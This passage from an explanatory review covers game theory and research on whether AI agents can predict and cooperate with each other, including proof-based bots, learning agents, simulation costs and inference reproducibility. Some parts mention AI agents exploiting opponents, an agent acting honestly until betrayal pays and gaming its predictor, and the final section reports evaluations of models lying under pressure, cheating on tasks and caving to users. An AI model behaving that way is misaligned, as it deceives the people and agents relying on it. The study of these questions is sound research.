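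With equal budgets, then, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 5 points, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome for large budgets, but they doubted the symmetry argument because a proof checker doesn't necessarily treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by proving their theorem for a proof system they built to treat the actions alike. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which.

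Even specialists can get these programs wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated as an easy exercise that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole if-then statement true. Since a proof would make the statement true, such a proof exists by Löb's theorem.

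These results suggest that better prediction doesn't always help cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could start defecting once they become transparent. They advise such institutions to adopt DupocBot's policy before becoming transparent. The same would apply to AI systems that cooperate by default and defect on evidence of defection.

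### What computers have checked

Because intuition is unreliable here, researchers in 2026 moved the theory into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers nine programs and the 45 ways of pairing them, including each with itself. An AI pipeline built on this work turns a plain-language description of a strategy into checked theorems about how that strategy plays. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes by itself.

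For their November paper, Duclaux and colleagues formalized the arithmetic and the proof lengths in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof that another proof is valid need only be longer than the original by a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound for their system, which is still enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

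The formalizations prove that the outcomes follow from the axioms, but they don't show that anyone could run the programs. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot's search as finite but impractical, and they worked out its moves by proving theorems about it from outside. Many of the outcomes still hold only when the budget exceeds some unknown threshold.

They also found that limiting PrudentBot's budget creates a problem. Nobody knows whether two budget-limited versions cooperate, or whether one cooperates with DupocBot. PrudentBot has to prove, within its budget, that its opponent's equally large search fails against a program that always defects. That proof can be longer than any the search itself considered. Without budgets, the extra axiom made the proof possible. With budgets, the outcome depends on an open question about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradictions.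 If no such proof is short enough, these programs all defect against each other.

### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

Separate developers would probably not all choose the same design, but Oesterheld shows that four designs cooperate in every combination: DupocBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so will my opponent".

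A short proof shows that DupocBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. So a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

With epsilon at 0.1, grounded FairBot cooperates one time in ten with a bot that always defects. If PrudentBot requires its opponents to always defect against such a bot, it rejects grounded FairBot, which then mostly defects in return. The two cooperate if PrudentBot accepts opponents that defect against such a bot at least 90 percent of the time. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

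Oesterheld's note ignores limits on proof length, so the results for PrudentBot depend on the open question about budgets. The four designs are also similar, since each defects against a constant defector all or most of the time. CupodBot doesn't depend on the wording of its opponent's code either, yet DupocBot still exploits it. Oesterheld told Filan that "robust" has no formal definition in this work. It is unclear, for example, how a robust program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time.

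Even if these programs cooperate with each other, players might not choose them, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program that could fully read each other, in which the kinds that scored above average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot sometimes took over completely, but it usually survived alongside constant cooperators and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with them. Three other sets of programs gave similar results. The researchers picked all these programs by hand, so a different selection might behave differently.

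Games with several good outcomes are harder. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which outcome to aim for, and the proofs don't help with that.

### Proving things about a neural network

Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems assume that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the computations may be intractably long.

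Neural networks add another obstacle. The derivation for two FairBots began with a rule written in their code, that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. A large network's weights contain no such explicit rule. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, a successful simulation of a program is itself a proof of what the program does, so a record of every calculation the network performs would prove what it outputs. But that proof would be as long as the computation, and if the network decides by predicting its opponent in the same way, the regress returns. A short proof would require a general fact about how the network makes decisions, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to extend the theory from toy programs to large networks.

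DupocBot defects against anything it can't analyse. Critch and colleagues note that an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward for cooperating, because DupocBot can't verify that it will. DupocBot would also defect against a trustworthy neural network that nobody can prove anything about.

Critch and colleagues argue that their results should extend beyond theorem provers to any reasoner that can represent numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect highly general AI systems to have these abilities. But an agent's action must also depend on its conclusions in a way that the other agent can verify, which good reasoning doesn't guarantee.

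The network could get around the problem by delegating the decision to a small program. If one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds let a published DupocBot decide where its money goes, the other fund's program would only have to prove something about a few lines of text, however complicated the AI that chose to use them. The work in Lean shows that current AI systems can prove such things. Delegation works best when cooperating is a definite action, such as transferring $10,000. If cooperating means working honestly on a joint project for a year, the small program would have to hand most of the decisions back to the network. Delegation also requires that the published program really controls the money.

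Another option is to leave the agents opaque and prove something about a wrapper that all their choices pass through. In Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, the wrapper has agents make binding declarations that they will cooperate or defect. The Lean proof shows that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, whatever the others do. However, this result applies to Stag Hunts, games in which a player who expects the others to cooperate already does best by cooperating. The wrapper removes the fear that the others will defect, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma players are also tempted to betray those who cooperate. The proof also assumes a trusted component that always reports truthfully.

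Agents might also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability $q$ if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. With a large enough budget, two of these bots both cooperate at least $2q - 1$ of the time, or 90 percent when $q$ is 0.95. This version allows for randomness in the opponent's behavior, but it still requires a proof about the probabilities.

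Levine suggests using logical induction when no proof is available yet. This method gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, like a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and revises the prices as proofs come in. It sets them so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. The agent then uses the price of "my opponent cooperates" as its confidence in that statement. But Löb's theorem is about proofs, so it doesn't guarantee that two agents who are merely confident in each other will cooperate.

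## Can equally capable agents learn to predict each other from experience?

To simulate a program or prove things about it, an agent needs the program itself. An agent that meets another company's AI system will more often have only a record of what that system did before. If the other system cooperates at random at a fixed rate of 70 percent, the agent can learn this by counting its moves. But the record is less useful if the other system is learning too, because it then describes earlier versions of a system that keeps changing, partly in response to the agent's own moves. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this policy drift. They add that two agents that model each other also have to forecast each other's forecasts, which brings back the regress.

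The standard example is repeated matching pennies. Each round, two players each turn a penny to heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the pennies match and loses one if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine that player 2 has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending on heads. Player 1 expects tails next, so it plays tails. But if player 2 forecasts equally well, it foresees that player 1 will act on this forecast and plays heads instead, which makes the forecast wrong.

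### When a little weight on the truth is enough

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which players learn to predict each other. The players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after any possible history. Each updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays whatever is best given its current beliefs. If each player's beliefs assign some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, both eventually forecast the course of play accurately. Their play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

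A small initial weight on the correct hypothesis is enough because wrong hypotheses lose weight quickly. Suppose a player thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the opponent always plays heads, and otherwise expects fair coin flips. Fair flips have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten heads in a row, so after ten heads the player considers the two hypotheses about equally likely. After 20, the player is 99.9 percent sure that the opponent always plays heads.

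Accurate forecasts don't guarantee cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if each of two players is sure the other will always defect, both will defect and both forecasts will be correct. Nachbar (1996), in an early version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that players can correctly forecast how play will actually go while being wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Perhaps each defector would start cooperating if the other did so once, but neither will find out because both always defect.

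### The grain of truth problem

Economists call Kalai and Lehrer's condition a "grain of truth". It is harder to meet than it looks, because a player's beliefs must give some probability to the opponent's actual strategy, and the opponent is also choosing the best strategy given its own beliefs.

Nachbar shows how such learning can fail in matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other must be using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin flip each round. A player with these beliefs can learn to predict an opponent who uses any of the three. But it should also act on what it learns, for example by watching the first round and then playing the best reply to what it saw. That plan isn't one of the three, so each player ends up using a strategy the other had ruled out.

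Suppose both players open with heads. Player 1 wants to match, so it stays with heads. Player 2 wants to differ, so it switches to tails for good. Player 1 has now seen heads followed by tails, which only the coin flip can explain, so it forecasts even odds forever, and player 2 wins every later round.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. If the list contains every strategy up to some level of complexity, the best way to exploit what a player learns is more complex than anything on it. If it contains every possible strategy, no beliefs can predict them all, because for any forecasting method there is an opponent that does the opposite of what it forecasts.

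Nachbar (1997) proves that in many repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. "Suitably diverse" means roughly that the beliefs don't favour any outcome in advance. For example, if a player can learn to predict some strategy, it can also learn to predict the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Nachbar claims only that caution and Bayesian updating can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail. Players who do succeed must already have been partly coordinated before the first round.

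Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks too much by requiring players to be able to predict every strategy on the list, including those of an opponent who hurts itself in order to hurt them. If both players want to choose the same side of the road, a rational opponent won't keep choosing the opposite side on purpose, so a player loses nothing by ruling that out. Norman shows that rational players can learn to predict each other in many such coordination games. The problem remains in matching pennies, where a rational player 2 wants to choose the opposite of what player 1 chooses.

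### Rational players who cannot be forecast

Nachbar's result concerns particular kinds of beliefs. Foster and Young allow the players any beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions, and let them plan as far ahead as they like. But they assume neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. In their example, the treat the loser buys the winner depends on how the pennies fall, and neither knows the other's tastes.

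Forecasts fail here because a perfectly rational player almost never randomises. If player 1 thinks player 2 has a 51 percent chance of playing heads, playing heads earns it 0.02 points on average and playing tails loses 0.02, so it plays heads for certain. It will flip a coin only if the two options are worth exactly the same to it. At any point in the game, there are only finitely many possible histories, so it could have reached only finitely many forecasts. The chance that its preferences make the two options exactly equal under one of those forecasts is zero. Both players therefore choose definite moves, but one of them always loses at matching pennies and would have played the other move if it had forecast correctly.

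This argument covers players who care only about the current round. The proof for players who plan ahead is harder but reaches the same conclusion, that with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young conclude that the forecast probability of some action is substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", however long the game continues.

The theorem assumes that players will not give up even a tiny expected gain, so it would not apply to an agent that randomizes between two nearly equal options. It also assumes that players learn only from each other's actions, so it does not rule out prediction by agents who can read each other's code.

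Neither impossibility result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is always the better move in a single round. Suppose each player believes that the other cooperates with some fixed but unknown probability, regardless of what has happened so far. The best reply is always to defect, which is the same as cooperating with a fixed probability of zero. Since neither player has a reason to cooperate, they easily learn to predict each other almost perfectly, but they earn 1 point per round instead of 3.

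### Reflective oracles

A general solution to the grain of truth problem needs a set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that set. The set of all computer programs doesn't work, because no program can compute the best reply to beliefs about every program.

The 2015 paper *Reflective Oracles* describes an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above one half?", even when the program itself consults the device. The device must answer "yes" if the probability is above the threshold in the question and "no" if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

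The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the device about whether the program itself will output 1, then do the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would then be false. But if the device returns "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, where random answers are allowed.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers agents that all have access to such an oracle. Their beliefs cover every environment that a program with the oracle could produce, including environments that contain other agents. The oracle also lets each agent compute its best reply to these beliefs, so the agents' own strategies are among those their beliefs cover. Each agent therefore assigns some probability to the others' actual strategies, even when the others are as powerful as itself.

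Nobody can use this as an algorithm. The proof shows that a consistent set of answers exists, but no computer program can produce all of them. The agents must also share one oracle, and there can be several consistent ones. Two CopyBots that ask the oracle about each other, instead of running each other, do whatever it predicts, whether that is mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The oracle ends the regress, but the outcome depends on which oracle they share.

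More recent theory adds self-prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent is uncertain about itself as well as about others, so it can reason about what an agent running a similar algorithm will do. The paper shows that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other and cooperate in ways that agents who treat themselves as separate from the world cannot. These agents start by giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, so they too are a theoretical standard that no real system can meet exactly.

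### Transparent agents that learn

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) tests what happens when agents that learn by trial and error can predict each other. Two reinforcement learners, each with full knowledge of the other's current policy, repeatedly played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their policies after each game. Each received 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 40 and the other received 0. A policy specified how often to predict the opponent, how to respond to each prediction, and what to do without one. Agents had to act without predicting at least one time in 1,000, so grounded FairBot was one of the policies they could learn.

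Simple learners, which changed their policies as if the opponent would stay the same, always ended up defecting. Hutter then started them close to grounded FairBot, and their cooperation still broke down after a few hundred updates. Against an opponent that is almost grounded FairBot, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than copying its predicted move, because copying occasionally passes on a defection. Both learners therefore relied less on prediction, which gave each less reason to cooperate with the other.

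Hutter also tested learners that considered how a change in their own policy would affect the opponent's next update. After 1,000 updates, these learners scored about 29 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation, averaged over 100 runs. Both kinds of learner could predict the opponent's current policy perfectly. The second kind cooperated because it also considered how the opponent would learn.

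The same ability helped much less in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Hutter used the same payoffs as before, except that both lost 30 points if neither swerved. Each learner could now gain by pushing the other into swerving. In one pairing, a learner averaged 39.4 points while its opponent averaged 1.0, even though the opponent assumed the other side would make larger updates and so in effect looked further ahead. With a cruder version of the method, each learner could expect the other to swerve, and both went straight.

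Hutter's policies consisted of a few probabilities, which are easy to read. Lin and colleagues wanted agents to respond to more complicated policies, so they had OpenAI's o4-mini write policies as ordinary code. The model received the opponent's current program, wrote a program in response, and revised it using error messages and the results of test games. Then the other side did the same. In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these games, the best combination of moves gave each player 11 points, but each lost 30 if one player made its move from that combination and the other made a particular wrong move. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the results varied widely and got worse in later updates.

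In all these tasks the agents shared a goal, so they had no reason to betray each other. The language model read the opponent's code while writing each program, but the finished programs did not read each other's code. If one side later swapped in a different program, the other side's program would not detect the change, whereas CliqueBot or FairBot would respond to the new code.

### Cooperation from a mixed training group

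In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no access to code. They trained small neural networks on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it got 2 points and the other player lost 1. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, which chose their moves based only on the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out during the game.

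The networks learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten training runs. Weis and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. When they told each network at the start what kind of opponent it faced, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy, the networks learned to defect against each other. The networks also learned to defect when they trained only against other learners.

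Further experiments suggest why. Networks that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Weis and colleagues froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the points. When two extorting networks then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate until both mostly did. With a second training method, some pairs later went back to defecting.

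The networks did need to infer what their opponents were doing, but cooperation disappeared when they had better information about the opponent. The mix of opponents mattered because it forced the networks to adapt during a game, which made them worth influencing. Networks learned to cooperate in the mixed group under both training methods. One method, which builds on the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues, had the network forecast the rest of the game and simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. The other was a standard method that did neither, so explicit forecasting wasn't necessary for cooperation.

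These networks had 100 rounds in which to reward and punish each other. The hopeful argument also covers agents that meet only once, which have no earlier rounds in which to learn about or influence each other.

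## How much computing does it take to predict an equal?

An agent that has another agent's program can simulate it even if the two have never met. But the simulation takes computing time, and the agent has to act before some deadline. This matters little if the other agent is much simpler. The hope that AI systems could cooperate this way, however, is about agents of similar ability, and simulating an equal takes about as much computing as the agent's own thinking.

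### Why there is no general shortcut

Some programs are easy to predict without running them. If a program calculates for an hour and then cooperates whatever the result, anyone can predict its choice by reading its last line. A forecaster that could find such a shortcut in every program would never need to simulate one.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves that no such forecaster can exist, by adapting a theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns published in the 1960s. Suppose every agent has 100 seconds to decide, and someone has written a forecaster that reads any agent's code and correctly reports within 90 seconds what the agent will do. Someone else could then write this agent:

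```
contrarian():
    if forecaster(contrarian) = cooperate:
        return defect
    otherwise:
        return cooperate
```

Contrarian has the forecast after 90 seconds and does the opposite, with time to spare. The forecast is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the forecaster is always right. So any method that predicts every agent correctly must take longer to predict some agents than those agents take to decide.

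The deadline makes this result more practical than Turing's older proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish. Lloyd counts a failure to answer by the deadline as a "no", so a forecaster can always get the answer by running the agent until then, but it can't always get the answer sooner.

Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof supports only a weaker claim, about methods that work for every agent. Some agents take less effort to predict, such as the program that always cooperates after an hour. A better computer also helps the forecaster. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that a modern machine easily gets a program's result before an older machine running the same program. A forecaster with a faster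 machine could predict Contrarian if Contrarian's machine were too slow to finish the forecast by the deadline.

Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1960s. Michael Scriven claimed that a person determined to avoid prediction is unpredictable in principle, because they can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The more either side calculates, the more the other has to calculate to keep up. Any given predictor or avoider could face an opponent with enough computing to finish, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that two opponents could both have enough against each other. Unlimited time wouldn't help, because each would wait for the other to stop.

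An agent that wants to cooperate has no reason to behave like Contrarian and would usually prefer to be easy to predict. But if two such agents each simulate the other first to check that it will cooperate, how long each calculation takes again depends on how long the other takes.

### Two agents with the same budget

Suppose two agents each have 100 units of computing before they must act, and thinking through the game once takes 40 units. Agent A can use 40 units to run a copy of agent B and another 40 to decide how to respond. The total is 80, so A has enough computing for one level of simulation.

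Now suppose B also simulates A before deciding. Running B faithfully then takes 80 units, 40 for the copy of A inside it and 40 for B's own thinking. A's own thinking takes another 40, which brings the total to 120, so A doesn't have enough computing for two levels of simulation. If both agents stop at one level, each simulates an opponent that simulates nobody, which is simpler than the opponent it faces.

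Doubling both budgets doesn't solve the problem. An agent needs $40(n+1)$ units to run $n$ levels of simulation, so a budget of 200 allows four levels. But an opponent that also uses four levels takes 200 units to copy, which leaves nothing for the agent's own decision. To simulate its opponent in full, an agent needs 40 units more than the opponent uses, and two agents can't both use more than each other. One of them can make itself predictable by using less computing than its budget allows.

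Grounded FairBot does not need a full copy because it stops at random, but it can still take a lot of computing. With epsilon at 0.1, the average chain of ten runs would use 400 units. Only two runs fit into 100 units, and the chain ends within two runs just 19 percent of the time. Raising epsilon to 1/3, the highest value that still deters defection, increases this to 56 percent.

### When agents know which level is the last

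In recursive joint simulation, where both agents watch the same nested simulations of their encounter, a limited budget causes a different problem. Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that can run only a limited number of simulations. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of going one level deeper each time, up to a maximum of three simulations. The real agents then see no simulations 20 percent of the time, one 16 percent, two 12.8 percent and three 51.2 percent.

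In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation unravels from the top:

1. An agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects.
2. An agent that has watched two has a 20 percent chance of being real. If it is simulated, the real agents above it will defect whatever it does. It gains nothing by cooperating, so it defects too.
3. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one simulation, and then to those that have watched none.

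If the device always ran exactly three simulations, the real agents would know they were real, and the simulations would make no difference.

Uncertainty about the last level can prevent this. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who pulls a lever to start each further simulation, then gets tired and stops at some unpredictable point. If each agent cooperates until it sees a defection, cooperating is at least as good as defecting as long as the agent's chance of being real is at most one half at every level the agents might reach.

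Being able to run many simulations is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. If both agents know that the device can never run more than 1,000 simulations, the same argument applies, starting at 1,000 and going down. Every real computer has a limit, so cooperation depends on the agents not knowing what it is or not following the argument to its end. This problem doesn't arise in some other games. For example, if a game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, agents can threaten to choose the bad one at the last level.

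### What a faithful copy needs

These calculations assume that a copy behaves like the original. For an AI agent built on a language model, having the weights is only the start. A faithful copy also needs:

- The right version of the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may change a model without changing its name.
- The full prompt, including any instructions from the owner. A single line telling the agent to defect against strangers could reverse the result.
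- The agent's memory, such as notes it kept from earlier tasks.
- The same tools, returning the same answers.
- Any private information that affects the decision, such as the highest price the owner will pay.
- The same sampling settings and random seed. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, and the seed is the number that determines these random picks.
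- Arithmetic that gives the same results each time.

Owners may not want to hand over all this information. Kovarik and colleagues think they shouldn't always have to, since people can keep their bank password private and still show that they don't plan to betray someone. But owners can safely withhold only information that wouldn't change the decision.

Reproducible arithmetic is harder than it sounds. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it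 as "New York City".

The differences came from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random choice of tokens.

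Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62 percent longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for reproducible output could slow down the others in its batch, cutting the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes reproducible calculations with minimal loss of speed, so the slowdown may largely disappear.

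A further problem is that two implementations can each give consistent results and still disagree with each other (*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, 2026). According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also change the output. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that, except in a few calculation routines, repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of several Nvidia chips, so an agent may not need the same hardware as the one it simulates.

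A copy can predict whether an agent will cooperate if it makes the same choice, even in different words. Rounding will rarely change a choice that isn't close, and predictions needed to be only about 71 percent accurate to make cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rounding could matter more for an agent that reasons at length before acting, because one different word early on can lead to a different line of thought. A missing prompt or memory could be much worse, since it might change the decision every time.

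### Cheaper forecasts

An agent that lacks the computing to run a full copy of another agent could train a small model to imitate that agent's past decisions. Suppose this model takes 4 units of computing to run instead of 40 and is right 90 percent of the time. If the first agent cooperates exactly when the model predicts cooperation, the other agent averages 2.7 points by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting, so it still does better by cooperating even though the model's errors reduce the reward.

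This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate whatever the other agent does. A model trained on small everyday deals could fail to detect an agent that stays honest until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. If the small model takes little computing to run, the other agent may be able to run it too and look for situations in which it wrongly predicts cooperation. A model that predicted past decisions accurately can therefore be unreliable against an opponent that wants to deceive.

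Stopping simulations at a fixed depth has a similar weakness. An agent might allow three levels and assume that everyone cooperates at the deepest one. This works against an opponent that behaves the same at every level, but not against one that can tell the simulations from the real game.

An agent can also reason from a coarse summary of the other agent, such as a general fact about how it makes decisions. This can go wrong if the other agent has enough computing to work out the resulting forecast. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows how this happens in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000.

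In the post's example, both sides search for proofs. The predictor considers only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses stronger axioms. The agent has no length limit, so it can work out what the predictor concluded. It treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can prove that the agent will do this, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the two sides swap proof systems and length limits, the agent does better despite having less computing. It takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

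A comment on the post suggests that taking both boxes might be right in the first case, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that has worked out its opponent's forecast may likewise consider the opponent's move settled and defect. An opponent that expects this will also defect, so both get 1 point instead of 3.

### What happens when simulation has a price

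Even agents that are able to simulate each other may prefer not to if simulation lowers their score. Suppose a player loses 0.1 points for each simulated run. With epsilon at 0.1, two grounded FairBots each lose points for nine runs on average, so each keeps 2.1 of its 3 points. But a player could instead submit a program that always cooperates, which earns the full 3 points against FairBot without simulating anything. Two FairBots are therefore no longer in equilibrium once simulation takes away any points. But if both players switch to programs that always cooperate, each can gain by defecting.

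*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this tension in a simpler game where only one side simulates. Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI first, and trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table shows what each side gains or loses in thousands of dollars, with Alice first.

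| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away, because Bobble would do best to have its AI steal the money. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Let $d$ be the probability that the AI defects. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever it reveals a defection, so it saves her $100d$ thousand dollars on average. She is willing to mix simulating with blind trust only if this equals the $7,000 cost of simulating, so $d$ must be 7 percent.

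Bobble's payoffs determine how often Alice simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not she simulates. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two choices earn the same on average if she trusts blindly one sixth of the time (25/150), so she simulates the other five sixths.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. But she loses her savings about 1.2 percent of the time, when she trusts the AI blindly and it defects.

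In this equilibrium, Alice simulates Bobble five sixths of the time even if simulation becomes cheaper, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If she simulated more often, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting her money, while simulating less often would lead Bobble to always defect. A lower cost instead makes Bobble defect less often. When simulation costs $1,000, Bobble defects 1 percent of the time and Alice gains $23,750. At $100, Bobble defects 0.1 percent of the time.

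At any cost above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears and Alice walks away. Even at $7,000, there is another equilibrium in which the AI defects at least 72 percent of the time, so simulating isn't worth the money and Alice walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any without it. They assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the AI can't react to being in one.

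The Prisoner's Dilemma has a second obstacle, because the simulating player is also tempted to defect. Kovařík and colleagues assume that this player, once it knows the other's move, always chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff. Alice would therefore trust an AI that cooperates, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would defect. Simulation helps there only if the player has also committed to cooperating with a cooperator.

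## How well do language models predict what other models will do?

An agent that can't run its opponent, because it lacks the computing power or the opponent's weights, can still predict what the opponent will do from its past behavior and from knowledge of other models. Researchers have recently tested how accurate such predictions are. Most of these tests don't involve reading an opponent's strategy code, which is a separate skill.

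### Forecasting one model from others

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models from six companies. That count includes three of the strongest models twice, because they ran each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Nine evaluations covered behaviors such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking policies. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user insists that it is wrong.

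Forecasters then estimated these rates. Blandfort and Pawar scored the estimates by correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its own past rates | 0.19 |
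| An outside model's answer, given the same past rates | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

The third row comes closest to one AI system forecasting another from experience. The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, knew which model it was profiling. Its forecasts were weak, though better than the target model's forecasts from the same record. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, so a newer model might do better.

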